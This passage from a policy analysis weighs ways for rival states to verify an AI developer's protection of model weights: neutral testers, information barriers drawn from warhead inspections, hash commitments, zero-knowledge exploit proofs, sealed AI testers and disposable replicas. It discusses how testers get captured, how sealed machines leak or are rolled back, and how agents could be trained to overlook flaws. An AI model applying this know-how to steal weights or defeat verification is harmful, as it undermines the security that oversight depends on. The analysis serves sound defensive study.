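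The Code is much looser than DORA, with no equivalent of the 12-week minimum or the detailed rules on testers' experience. Developers describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office, and no foreign government receives the results of a review. Still, a developer that has been through several such reviews would know how to manage outside testers, and would probably accept a neutral team more readily than a developer that has never worked with outside testers.

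### Crypto AG

The history of Crypto AG is a good reason to distrust neutral firms. More than 120 governments bought encryption machines from this Swiss company, partly because Switzerland was neutral. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed, from internal intelligence histories, that the CIA and the West German intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies helped design the machines and made sure that many of them used encryption they could break. Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American military governments bought equipment that let the Americans and Germans read their messages.

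A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the owners' names. Most of the employees did not know who they worked for, so background checks on them would have found nothing wrong. The sabotage was in the design of the product, and engineers who noticed weaknesses did not get an honest explanation. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen on suspicion of spying and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the arrangement. The press then ran stories about the company, but it kept selling its products. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later concluded that Swiss intelligence had known the truth since 1993.

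A testing firm with a hidden owner could do similar damage. If the rival owned it, the host would unknowingly give its design documents to the rival. If the host owned it, the rival would get worthless clean results. Requiring the firm to disclose its owners would help, but Crypto AG's owners went to great lengths to avoid questions about ownership. Letting both governments examine the testers' tools would be more useful, since a tool can be built to miss a particular flaw just as a cipher machine can be built to use a weak code.

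The Soviet Union and China, whose communications the Americans most wanted to read, never bought encryption machines from the Swiss firm Crypto AG because they suspected its links with the West. Today's rivals would be just as suspicious of a neutral firm, even if it were independent. Using international staff would not guarantee neutrality either. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM, the UN body inspecting Iraq's weapons, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership.

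### The cost of a captured team

Suppose 500 of 1,000 hosts have an access path, and a neutral team has a 50% chance of finding a path where one exists. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the host has captured the team through bribery, blackmail or hidden ownership, and that a captured team always reports that it found nothing. Of the 500 hosts with a path, honest teams test 450 and miss the path at 225, and captured teams report nothing at the other 50. Together with the 500 hosts that have no path, that makes 775 clean results, of which 275, or about 35%, are from hosts with a path. Without any risk of capture, the figure would be 33%.

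In the formula, the power *d* becomes *d*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the chance of capture. The table gives the chance that a path remains after a clean result if the rival starts with even odds that one exists.

| Power of the test | No capture | 10% chance of capture | 30% chance of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17% | 22% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 35% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 42% | 44% |

A neutral team needs skill as well as honesty. A strong team with a 30% chance of being captured gives slightly better assurance than a team of middling skill that could never be captured. If a team has only a 30% chance of finding a weakness that exists, its report adds little assurance even if the team is perfectly honest. That figure may be realistic for a neutral team testing the attack paths available to a top intelligence service.

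*c* should be the chance that the testers are captured at a host where a path to the weights exists. A bribed team at a secure host reports the same thing as an honest one, so its dishonesty does not harm the rival. A host that knows about a serious weakness will try harder to bribe the testers than a host that thinks it is safe, so the average rate of corruption among testers is probably too low a value for *c*.

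The neutral team's test gives better assurance than a rival's test with a power of 0.8 if the rival would conceal more than about 44% of its findings. If the rival conceals half, for example, the chance of a path is 38%, against 35% with the neutral team. With a neutral team, the host also avoids giving its plans directly to the state most likely to use them.

Two separate neutral teams would give the rival still more assurance. If each has a power of 0.5 and a 10% chance of capture, independently of the other, two clean results leave a 23% chance of a path. But a second team doubles the number of outsiders who know the host's secrets. If each team has a 10% chance of passing them to the rival, there is a 19% chance that at least one will. The rival gains assurance from the extra team and the host bears most of the risk, so they are unlikely to agree easily on how many teams to use.

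### Do AI agents close the skill gap?

Neutral teams used to lack people who could find new flaws quickly, and AI agents can now do much of that work. The university network trial showed that a small firm can afford them. If half the likely access paths run through software, and agents raise a neutral team's power on those from 0.5 to 0.8 and leave it at 0.5 on the rest, the team's overall power rises to 0.65. With a 10% chance of capture, the chance that a path exists after a clean result then falls from about 35% to about 29%.

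AI agents could also reduce the risk of leaks from a testing team. Three experts with many agents might do the work of 39 people, leaving a foreign intelligence service far fewer people to recruit. After the test, the team can erase an agent's records but not a person's memory.

The gap between neutral testers and a top state would narrow less than this suggests, because states use AI agents too. Their agencies can combine these with secret exploits, informants and access to suppliers that a neutral team will never have. The remaining attack paths would increasingly be those that depend on people and equipment, where neutral testers are weakest.

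The team would also have to decide whose agents to use. The strongest models come from American and Chinese companies, so a neutral team testing one of those companies might have to rent its agents from the host or from a company in the rival's country. A developer that runs the agents on its own servers could see what they found. It might also have trained them to overlook a certain kind of flaw, and the testers would be unlikely to notice. The team could avoid the first problem by downloading a model and running it on isolated machines, though that model may be less capable. It could reduce the second by running agents from both countries on the same target and comparing their findings.

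## Sealing the results

Even an honest neutral team must report something to the rival, and that report may help someone steal the weights later. The shortest useful report is a single word, pass or fail. Arms controllers have studied such reports for decades, because an inspector who examines a nuclear warhead closely enough to know that it is real also learns something about how to build one. Their solution is an information barrier, a device that processes secret measurements and releases only an agreed answer.

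### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

The United States began with a trial that hid nothing from inspectors. From 1967, American inspectors with cameras, scales and radiation detectors watched workers take apart 40 real warheads and 32 fakes. According to Hafemeister's *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency*, the official report concluded that such inspections would reveal classified information, though redesigned buildings and equipment could protect it.

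Even a radiation reading can reveal more than is needed to confirm that a warhead is present. In July 1989, Soviet and American scientists pointed a gamma-ray detector at a warhead on the Soviet cruiser Slava for 24 minutes. The reading confirmed that the warhead contained uranium and plutonium. It also showed uranium-232, from which the scientists could tell that the Soviet Union had put its uranium through a reactor before enriching it.

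Sometimes a crude measurement is enough to verify compliance. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the similar-looking SS-25. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the pattern of neutrons outside a missile's canister. The measurement revealed no critical information about the warheads' design.

The most ambitious attempt was the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, which involved the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The aim was for the two countries to submit classified material from their weapons to the IAEA for indefinite monitoring, with no right to take it back, according to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, reports that the project's experts considered every available method of measurement and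 found that all of them could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

The experts therefore designed a barrier that checks three properties of a sealed container. The container must hold plutonium. The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 must be 0.1 or less, which marks the metal as weapons-grade. The mass must exceed a minimum the parties agree on for each facility. A gamma-ray detector and a neutron counter take the measurements, a computer compares them with these limits, and the inspectors see only whether the item passed. The project's experts built and demonstrated a prototype, and engineers demonstrated a later one in 2009.

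### Who builds the device?

The host has reason to fear that a device built by the inspectors contains a hidden recorder, and the inspectors that a device built by the host will always show a pass. The Trilateral experts considered two ways around this. The IAEA could build the device and the two states could review it, which might take as long as 18 months. Alternatively, the states could build several copies, and the IAEA would take a sample away to examine and put the rest under seal. The experts thought the second option was more workable.

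Suppose the host builds ten devices. The inspectors pick five at random to take apart, and use one of the others. If the host has tampered with one device, that device has a 50% chance of escaping examination and then a one-in-five chance of being the one used, so the tampering succeeds 10% of the time. Tampering with two devices lowers the chance to about 9%, because the inspectors are more likely to find at least one of them.

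This assumes that the examination always reveals tampering, which is optimistic for a modern chip. The inspectors also had to check the Trilateral equipment against unclassified samples, which might be quite unlike real warhead parts. An altered device could measure the samples correctly but give false readings for the warheads.

The Initiative ended before anyone settled this. According to Cliff and colleagues, it also left open what should happen if an item fails. Politics did more than engineering to end the project. The Americans wanted to submit whole plutonium cores, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA could not get Moscow's permission to negotiate an agreement, and new governments in both countries had other priorities. The experts left a draft agreement, which Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think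 could serve as the basis for a future one.

### A pass-or-fail penetration test

An information barrier for model weights needs something that a machine can check, which could be a small piece of the weights. Before the test, the host cuts the file into pieces and computes a hash of each, a short code that changes completely if anything in the piece changes. The device stores these hashes. If the testers reach any copy of the weights, including a forgotten one on an engineer's laptop, they take one piece, too small to be useful to a thief, and enter it into the device. The device computes the piece's hash, finds a match and displays "fail". If they enter nothing before the deadline, it displays "pass".

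The host gets the full findings separately, and the rival sees only the verdict. The testers can't fake a success, because they would have to reach a copy of the weights to produce a piece of them. But they can hide a success by not submitting the piece. The host can cheat by supplying hashes of the wrong file, so someone has to check that the hashes match the model in use.

In the base case, a test with a power of 0.8 finds the access path at 40 of the 50 hosts that have one. If there is a 10% chance that the verdict is false in the host's favour, as with the tampered device above, the device shows a pass at 4 of those 40 hosts. It also shows a pass at the 10 hosts where the testers missed the path and at the 50 that have none. Of the 64 passes, 14 are wrong, so a clean result leaves about a 22% chance that a path exists, compared with 17% for an open report from honest testers.

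Losing five percentage points would be a small sacrifice for keeping the host's secrets, but a sealed report does not keep them from the testers. In a warhead inspection, a detector takes the measurements while the inspectors stay outside the barrier, whereas penetration testers take the measurements themselves and will remember what they find. If they work for the rival, their own government can ask them about it as soon as they get home, so the one-word report would hide the findings from everyone except the state most likely to use them.

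A barrier therefore makes sense only with testers who don't answer to the rival. With a neutral team that has a power of 0.5 and a 10% chance of capture, adding a device with a 10% chance of a false verdict raises the remaining probability from 35% to 37%. The device protects against a careless or overly detailed report, but not against a team member who sells the details privately.

### Findings locked until repair

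The rival may eventually want more than a one-word result, once the information is less dangerous. A cryptographic commitment lets the testers commit to their findings now and reveal them later. They write the report, add a long random string and compute a hash of the combined text. The rival receives only the hash. When the host has made its repairs, it hands over the report and the string, and the rival computes the hash again. If the hashes match, the report has not been changed.

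The random string matters because some reports are easy to guess. Without it, the rival could write out a thousand likely findings, hash each one and look for a match. If the team sends one hash per finding, the rival also learns how many findings there are. To prevent this, the team could send a fixed number of hashes every time, say 50, and fill the spare reports with nonsense.

Anthropic already uses this method for the flaws its models find in open-source software, and its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the stages. Before the company tells a program's maintainers about a flaw, the public sees only a hash and a date. Once it has told them, the public ledger also shows the flaw's severity. The program's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure window closes, and readers can then download the details and check them against the hash. If Anthropic withdraws a finding,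 the hash stays on the ledger.

The ledger also shows how long a host might keep its reports closed. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. If a host had to open a report only after making the repair, it could keep the report closed by leaving the flaw unfixed. If it had to open the report on a fixed date, the rival might learn of an attack path that still worked. An agreement could instead count any report still closed after a deadline as a failed test, which would give the host a reason to finish the repair.

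The description of an attack path can still help a thief after the path is repaired, because the thief may need to replace only one step. The testers could limit this risk by hashing each step separately, so that the host could reveal the report on a flaw in its remote-access program without revealing the layout of the building.

Researchers have developed the same idea for warheads. *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System* (Brown, 2023) describes a demonstration that arms control experts gave to American officials in December 2022. They made up 50 warheads, half American and half Russian, and wrote a "passport" for each, listing its movements, maintenance and escorts. The two states would exchange only hashes of these records. Each could then challenge the other to open a particular entry, and compare it with what its own intelligence agencies knew. A match would give the challenger more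 confidence in the entries that stayed closed.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, a later paper by Perry and Daniil Zhukov (2025), describes a system that links the entries for each warhead in a chain, so a state cannot rewrite an old one undetected. The system combines American and Russian hash functions and stays secure as long as one of them does, so neither government has to trust the other's hash function. The Trilateral experts found no comparable solution for their hardware, where a single hidden recorder would have defeated the barrier.

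A host could keep a similar passport for each copy of the weights, recording when staff made, moved or deleted the copy. But the leader of the demonstration's technical team acknowledged that the system would track only declared warheads. Passports for weights would likewise miss a copy that an engineer had forgotten.

Commitments would also help when a host plants flaws to check whether testers report everything. If the host sends the testers a hash of its list of planted flaws before the test, it can't add a flaw to the list afterwards and accuse the testers of hiding it.

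A commitment shows only that the report is the one the testers sealed. If they sealed a trivial flaw and withheld a serious one, the hash would still match.

### Proving an exploit without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an exploit, the statement might be "I know an input that makes this program unlock the door without the password." The prover runs the program on a simulated processor with the secret input and records every step. The proof then shows the verifier that each step followed the processor's rules and that the last one unlocked the door, without revealing the input.

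Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, made this work for programs on the MSP430, a small processor common in embedded devices. They used public hacking exercises in which the player has to open a smart lock. The table gives four of their results on a rented machine with 32 virtual cores.

| Exercise | Processor cycles | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
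|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | 2,392 | 22 seconds | 7 seconds | 295 MB |
| Hanoi | 6,199 | 25 seconds | 18 seconds | 322 MB |
| Novosibirsk | 19,833 | 89 seconds | 63 seconds | 1,100 MB |
| Vladivostok | 50,823 | 454 seconds | 152 seconds | 6,048 MB |

These are tiny programs. The system proved about 216 instructions a second and needed 119 kilobytes for each instruction. At that rate, an exploit that ran for a billion instructions, a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer, would take 54 days to prove and fill 119 terabytes. Newer systems called zero-knowledge virtual machines do much better. Their proofs are short, and a verifier can check one in milliseconds even if the original computation took hours, according to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026).

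The method has limits besides speed. Green and colleagues could not handle exploits that depend on physical faults in memory or flaws in the processor's design, and their proofs reveal how long the exploit runs. The verifier also needs a copy of the program, which suits blockchains because their code and state are public. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) explains how a researcher could prove that a secret series of transactions drains an account by publishing only the state before and after. But an AI developer would have to show the rival the custom software that guards its weights, which is one of the things it most wants to hide. Proofs of this kind also cannot cover an attack path that includes a bribed employee or an unlocked loading bay.

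Such a proof can also show only that a path exists. A rival wants assurance from a clean result, but a team that found no path cannot use this method to prove that none exists. The method is useful when the testers find a way in. The host could not dismiss the finding as an exaggeration, and the two sides could agree a payment for it before the testers handed it over. With the patched program, the testers could also prove that the same input no longer works, although a slightly different one might. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that proves the opposite kind of claim, that a secret program meets a public specification.

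Flawed checking software can also accept a false proof. In March 2026 Google announced a way for future quantum computers to break the cryptography behind many cryptocurrencies with fewer resources, and published a proof in support. Babbush and Neven (2026) argued in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that the proof let others verify the result without showing attackers how to achieve it. About two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits, whose engineers had worked on the smart-lock proofs, published a forged proof that Google's original checking code accepted.

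Google's program simulated the secret quantum circuit and counted its most expensive operations. Trail of Bits forged a proof by giving these operations invalid codes, so the program carried them out but didn't count them (*We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). The count in the forged proof was zero, compared with at least 2.1 million for Google's circuits. Google fixed the code, and its scientific result stands.

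Thieves used a similar flaw to take about $1.9 million from the cryptocurrency service Payy in September 2026, according to *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026). The bug was in Payy's proof system, although Payy's own part of the code was correct. The paper also warns that an error in a compiler, the program that translates code for a machine, can produce a valid proof about the wrong program. An attacker who knew of such an error could use it as a back door, and an intelligence agency that collects zero-days might well have one for the proof software too.

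Google's secret did not last long either. Two months after the announcement, a French researcher published circuits that need similar resources, which he had worked out from Google's earlier papers. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) gives reasons why the man who found Google's circuits would now publish openly. An announcement draws attention to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists can make it much easier to find. A violent government could also learn from the proof whom to threaten for the answer. Two states could avoid most of these problems by keeping their proofs between themselves, but the rival would still learn which program to study.

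### An AI tester that forgets

The two states could instead give the job to an AI agent and erase its memory afterwards. The agent would run in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the machine's owner. The chip can also sign a statement of which program is running inside, so both sides can check it from a distance, a process called remote attestation.

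The two sides first agree on the AI model and the program around it, and each checks the attestation. The host then loads its code and design documents, and the rival loads its secret exploits. The agent searches for an access path for an agreed time. The machine releases one word at an agreed moment and erases everything else.

*NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes this arrangement for inventors. An inventor who explains an idea to a buyer risks losing it without being paid, but a buyer won't pay for an idea it hasn't seen. If each sends an AI agent into the sealed machine, the agents can discuss the idea and release only the agreed outcome. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) tests agents in this situation. In one scenario, the agent only reads that it is in a sealed machine that will erase the talks if there is no deal. In another, it also has a tool for checking the attestation.

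This approach appeals to rival states because neither has to give anything away. A rival that holds back its best zero-days in an ordinary test could load them here, because the host would never see them, and it would have no finding to conceal. But this works only while the agent stays inside the machine and just reads. Once it attacks the live system, the host's logs record its methods, and the agent needs an outside connection that could carry secrets.

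An agent that only reads can't find a guard who lets strangers in or a cable missing from the plans. Suppose half the likely paths run through software it can study, and it finds 80% of those, so its overall power is 0.4. With a 10% chance of a false verdict, a clean result leaves a 39% chance that a path exists. That is worse than with the neutral human team and a barrier, but the host reveals far less.

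Sealed machines have leaked before. *Conditional Recall* (2025), which studies a similar use of AI agents, cites attacks that extracted secrets by timing memory use or by exploiting instructions that the processor ran in advance. Someone who controls the building can also learn from the machine's outward behaviour. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), an observer may see which tools the agent called, how many rounds the work took and how much memory it read, even if every message stays secret. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) argues that the protection has to cover the whole path, including the stored data, the agent's tools and the separate chips on which the AI model mostly runs.

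The best-known sealed environments come from Intel, AMD and Arm, so a Chinese government would have to trust American or British designs. The draft SL5 standard also notes that the security model of current AI chips leaves out physical attack, and in this test one party would have the machine in its own building. The two states could run the test on two machines, one from each country, and accept a pass only if both machines reported one. The host's machine alone could not then produce a false pass. But the second machine would put the host's secrets at greater risk, because a leak from either machine could expose them.

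Erasing the report also removes the evidence the accused government would need to show an error in it. An AI tester sometimes reports flaws that don't exist, and outsiders can't tell how often if the findings stay secret. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's Mythos, and also says similar models that find nearly every real flaw report plausible-sounding flaws in correct code. Suppose the agent wrongly fails 10% of the secure hosts. In the base case, with a power of 0.8 and a 10% chance of a false pass, it would correctly fail 36 hosts and wrongly fail 5, so about one accusation in eight would be false.

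One compromise is to encrypt the report and split the key so that the two governments can open it only together. An innocent host could then clear itself, although the rival would learn whatever else was in the report.

### Counting what the answers give away

A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, but 20 well-chosen answers can single out one possibility in a million. William Moon, who led the work on warhead passports, compared the challenges to the game Battleship, in which players use each hit or miss to decide where to aim next. Brown notes that the challenger doesn't have to say what prompted the question.

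Which questions the rival can ask matters more than how many. The answer to "Is there any access path?" would give it little help in stealing the weights, but the answer to "Would this exploit get in?" would reveal whether an exploit it already has will work. Suppose the rival has 16 exploits, and exactly one of them works against the host. If it can ask about any group of exploits, it can identify the working one with four answers. From a single question about all 16, it would learn only that trying them might be worthwhile.

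Separate verdicts on each layer of security are dangerous for the same reason. At SL5 the host needs all eight results, but a rival that saw them would know which layers to avoid and which to attack. The rival should get one combined verdict, and the two sides should settle the scope and the questions before the first test. Otherwise the rival could ask for a second test that leaves out one supplier. If the verdict changed from fail to pass, the successful attack probably went through that supplier.

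A sealed machine can reveal more results than anyone agreed to. *When Agents Handle Secrets* warns that an attacker may be able to restore such a machine to an earlier state that would still appear genuine. The attacker could then rerun the test with one document missing, and repeat this until the verdict changed. To prevent this, the machine needs a counter that nobody can turn back.

The length of the answer is easier to control than its content. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes that an AI system's outputs may reveal more than its users intended even if the inputs stay sealed. It proposes that agents declare what they disclose in a separate protected ledger, which added only 0.44% to task time in one benchmark. A one-word verdict needs less supervision, provided it always comes at a fixed time, because the delay could carry a message if the machine could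 vary the timing.

### Severity, cause and repair

The two sides can agree on most of the test's conditions in advance, so the rival will know them. The details of a failure are harder to do without. The verdict would be "fail" whether the testers guessed a password in nine seconds or needed months and three zero-days, but in the first case criminals could already have the weights. The verdict could instead name the weakest attacker on RAND's scale who could get in. Including "none", there would be six possible answers, and most of the extra information would go to a rival that already knows its own capacity.

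The rival's response to a failure should depend on its cause. A forgotten account suggests carelessness, whereas a deliberate hole in the cap on outgoing data suggests that the host never meant to comply. A one-word verdict doesn't distinguish between them, and the Trilateral experts had no agreed procedure for resolving a failure. A joint panel could open the sealed finding, but the rival's members would then see how the testers got in.

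A pass after an earlier fail doesn't prove that the host made the repair, because the testers may have missed the path this time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the host left it open. Testers who remember the path can go straight back to it, so with a 10% chance of a false verdict, a pass leaves about a 9% chance that the path is still open. An AI agent that has forgotten the path has to find it again. If it has an 80% chance of finding it, and the same chance of a false verdict, a pass leaves about a 22% chance that the path is still open. The machine could store the path in encrypted form and load it for the retest, but the host would then have to leave a working description of its weakness in a machine that it doesn't fully trust.

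## Testing a disposable replica

A sealed report limits what the rival's government hears about an attack, but the red team still works inside the host's live system, close to the real weights. To avoid this, the host could build a copy of its system without the weights, let the rival attack the copy, and then destroy it.

### Building, attacking and destroying the copy

A large AI data centre holds thousands of expensive chips, so the host would probably copy only the most important parts: the machines that store the weights, the software through which employees use them, and the network and locks around them. It would replace the weights with a file of random numbers of the same size. Unless the testers have to move as much data as a thief would, the test can't measure whether the host notices a theft in time. If the software needs a working model, the host can use an old one it has already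 released publicly. It would also create new passwords and keys, and accounts for invented employees with the same permissions as real ones.

The rival's team attacks the copy for an agreed period, with design documents and a staff login if the test is white-box. Afterwards the host shreds the disks and circuit boards, and no part of the copy can go into service, because the team may have hidden malicious code in the permanent software inside a chip. Wiping the hardware and reinstalling its software would not remove that code.

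Testing a replica protects the live weights during the test, since the team can steal only random numbers. The passwords the team collects don't work on any other system, and it doesn't meet the few engineers who handle the real weights. The testers can also use methods that no host would allow on a live system, such as cutting the power, removing chips from their boards or releasing self-spreading code. Because no testers enter the live system, a thief there can't pass for one.

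A replica also makes it easier to plant flaws to measure how likely the test is to find a flaw. Each planted flaw can be a working attack path, because there is nothing to steal at the end of it. The host would still have to seal its list of planted flaws before the test, so that it could not dismiss a real finding as a planted one.

Destroying the replica after the test does not erase what the team has learned about how the host arranges its defences. The rival could use that knowledge to rehearse an attack on a copy of its own, as the United States did before Stuxnet. Any software flaw that the two systems share also remains in the live one until the host repairs it. If the replica closely resembles the live system, a failed attack is stronger evidence that the live system is secure, but the team also learns more that would help a thief.

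A rival that would hide a path it found in a live test would also hide one it found in the copy. If there is only a 60% chance that the path also exists in the live system, keeping it secret and reporting it both lose 40% of their value, so keeping it secret is still the better choice for the rival.

### The centre at Sergiev Posad

The nearest precedent comes from the protection of nuclear warheads. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia had to move thousands of warheads into storage sites whose security was getting worse. The United States paid for improvements through the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which Congress created in 1991. Russia wanted the equipment, but its law made the locations of the sites state secrets.

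General Yevgeny Maslin led the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the Russian defence ministry that looks after nuclear warheads. According to *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014), the programme's official history, Maslin proposed that the Americans pay for a test centre at Sergiev Posad, a military site about 30 miles northeast of Moscow. The two sides had an unwritten understanding that a "curtain" would separate the centre, where access would be fairly open, from the real storage sites, which would stay closed.

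The Security Assessment and Training Center opened on 1 November 1999. Its main jobs were to test security equipment and procedures and to train Russian guards to use them, according to the Pentagon's press release (USIS Washington File's *Joint U.S.-Russia Nuclear Security Training Center Opens* (1999)). Maslin's successor, General Igor Valynkin, told reporters that when the programme began seven years earlier, nobody had thought the two countries could work together on guarding warheads (Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-Russia Nuclear Assistance Centres Open* (1999)).

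American and Russian specialists met at the centre for more than a year to agree on a standard set of equipment. It included cameras, intrusion sensors, access controls, vehicle barriers, detectors for explosives and nuclear material, and a system to connect them all. The centre also had a shooting range, drug and alcohol tests and lie detectors for checking the guards, and a computer program called ASSESS that simulated attacks on a storage site by intruders and dishonest staff. ASSESS came from the US Department of Energy, and the Russian ministry agreed to use it only after years of negotiation.

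The Americans paid, and the engineering company Bechtel installed the equipment. The Russian staff wrote the test procedures and ran the tests. *Focus on Nuclear Material and Weapon Security* (2003), a newsletter from Sandia National Laboratories, the American laboratory that gave technical advice, says the centre was meant to combine and test equipment for the storage sites and to train Russian technicians to install, maintain and operate it.

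This was equipment testing between cooperating states. The staff checked whether sensors and alarms worked, and Harahan doesn't mention any American team that tried to break in as a thief would. The United States also wanted to keep the warheads from terrorists and other governments, not steal them, so it had much less reason to hide any weakness it found than a state that wanted the host's AI model for itself.

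The centre also copied equipment, not any particular storage site. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), the first stage of improvements, mostly fencing, cost about $1 million a site and needed little study of the site, while the full set cost about $10 million a site and required an assessment of each site's vulnerabilities. Tests at Sergiev Posad could therefore show that a sensor worked, but not where a distant storage site needed one.

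### Locked out of the real sites

By 2003 the Pentagon had spent $35 million on testing and evaluating the full set of equipment at the centre, but Russia was still keeping American officials out of almost all the sites where it was supposed to go. They had visited only two, both used for demonstrations. Harahan describes one of these, at Aleysk, where Russia had already disbanded the missile division. The Americans didn't ask to enter the bunkers, only to see the fences, gates and guard posts, so that they could design the improvements and check that they had been installed before paying.

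There were no such visits for the 123 kilometres of fencing that the Pentagon bought and the Russian ministry agreed to install at its own expense. In spring 2002 the ministry reported that it had installed 42 kilometres and was more than two years behind schedule. According to GAO, the ministry gave the total length but not the locations or number of sites.

The two governments had worked out a way to check some of this without letting Americans in. They kept a camera in a locked box some distance from the storage site, sealed by both sides. During an audit, the American team leader unlocked the box and handed the camera to a Russian officer, who went to the site and brought back time-stamped photographs of the new fence and sensors. Senator Richard Lugar, one of the programme's founders, persuaded other members of Congress to accept this. The photographs were good evidence that a fence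 existed, but they couldn't show whether its alarm worked or whether anyone responded to it.

By 2001 Bill Moon, the American manager, had concluded that he could not justify paying for more projects without access. The attacks of 11 September that year changed Russian policy, and the chief of the General Staff offered access to eight sites. But the Bush administration would not certify that Russia was complying with arms control agreements, which stopped new contracts for much of 2002. The two defence ministries signed an access agreement in February 2003.

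The Russian Navy had been much more open. By January 2003 the US Department of Energy had improved security at 33 of the 36 naval warhead sites on its list and had visited 24 of those 33. The Navy still kept tight control. At first it insisted that the same team of only four Americans work at every site. Nobody could publish anything without the consent of all the parties, and the Navy inspected and certified each finished project before the Americans saw it. American officials gave GAO two possible reasons for the Navy's greater openness. The energy department sent civilian experts, whereas the Pentagon sent military staff, and the 12th Main Directorate may have considered its storage sites more sensitive under Russian law.

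Four years later, the main concern had shifted from installing the equipment to maintaining it. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reports that the two departments had finished work at 62 warhead sites but had no agreement with Russia on follow-up visits to the 44 permanent storage sites where they were installing equipment. The risk was already evident at a facility that held nuclear material rather than warheads. The Americans finished improvements there in 1998, but Russia kept them out from 1999 to 2002. When they returned, they found the equipment in severe disrepair and spent about $800,000 on repairs.

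Remote video let the Americans work at some buildings that Russia had kept closed, and at the weapons laboratory in Snezhinsk they used video and photographs to assess part of a building they could not enter. But Rosatom, the state nuclear agency, refused a camera system that Russian officials themselves would have used to check that guards were awake and following the rules. The US government had already bought 367 of the cameras and was still paying to store them in 2006.

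Testing a replica of a weight store would lead to the same dispute. Maslin's curtain protected Russia's secrets and gave the Americans somewhere to work, but it gave them no evidence about the real sites. A rival that attacked a copy would also need to know whether the live system matched it, but the host would have built the copy to keep the rival out of the live system.

### The 1994 exchange agreement

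American and Russian weapons laboratories also shared information directly. In December 1994 the US energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, and Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, signed an agreement to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994) allows the exchange of unclassified information only. Either side could mark information it shared as sensitive, and the other side then had to limit how many people saw it and get consent before passing it to a third party. The committees that ran the exchange decided everything by consensus, so either government could block a topic.

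One project came close to swapping replicas. Andrey Sviridov, of the Russian automation institute VNIIA, describes it in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*, a collection of participants' memories compiled by Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos. Each side had built a system for monitoring warheads in their containers. Sandia and VNIIA exchanged systems, and each tested the other's. Both systems worked and did much the same job. Neither laboratory had to visit a place where the other country kept warheads. The Russian system later had further trials at a defence ministry research centre in St Petersburg, also not a storage site.

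The host of a replica could face a problem that Evgeny Avrorin, from the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, recalls from 1988, when the Soviet Union and the United States measured each other's nuclear tests. The Soviet side feared that the measuring cables would also pick up signals that revealed something secret, but it could not easily explain the fear without giving away the secret. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement did not need. A host could similarly leave out of its copy whatever the test doesn't need. But the rival would have to trust that the missing part was irrelevant, because the host might be unable to explain why it was.

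The exchange lasted until 2005 and produced more than 100 joint projects, according to *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, an article by participants for CISAC, Stanford University's centre on international security. The participants say the work never endangered either side's nuclear secrets, but that is their own judgement, and a side that had learned something useful would not have announced it.

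Participants disagree about why the exchange ended. Some blame American demands about legal liability, others blame Russian security rules, and several say the work had drifted from safety towards arms control. Rodion Voznyuk, also from Snezhinsk, gives the reason most relevant to replicas: his side wanted to model the dismantling of warheads on computers, and the authorities refused. He told Hecker that it is hard to keep to general concepts in such areas because sooner or later you have to be specific. Cooperation went well when the two sides tested generic containers and sensors. A replica of a weight store could meet the same objection as the warhead models, since it is worth testing only if it is specific.

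### What a copy leaves out

A replica's fidelity is the chance that an attack path in the live system also appears in the replica. Testers can find only the paths that the replica contains, so the test's power must be multiplied by the replica's fidelity.

In the base case, 50 of 100 hosts have an access path. If the fidelity is 60%, the path appears in 30 of the 50 copies. A team with a power of 0.8 finds it in 24 of them. The other 26 hosts with a path get a clean result, as do the 50 secure hosts, so 26 of 76 clean results are wrong, or about 34%. Testing a copy reduces the power of the test from 0.8 to 0.48.

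| Fidelity of the copy | Power of the test | Chance of a path after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 17% |
| 80% | 0.64 | 26% |
| 60% | 0.48 | 34% |
| 30% | 0.24 | 43% |
| 0% | 0 | 50% |

If the rival also conceals half of what it finds, testing a replica with 60% fidelity leaves a 43% chance that there is an attack path to the weights, which is hardly better than no test.

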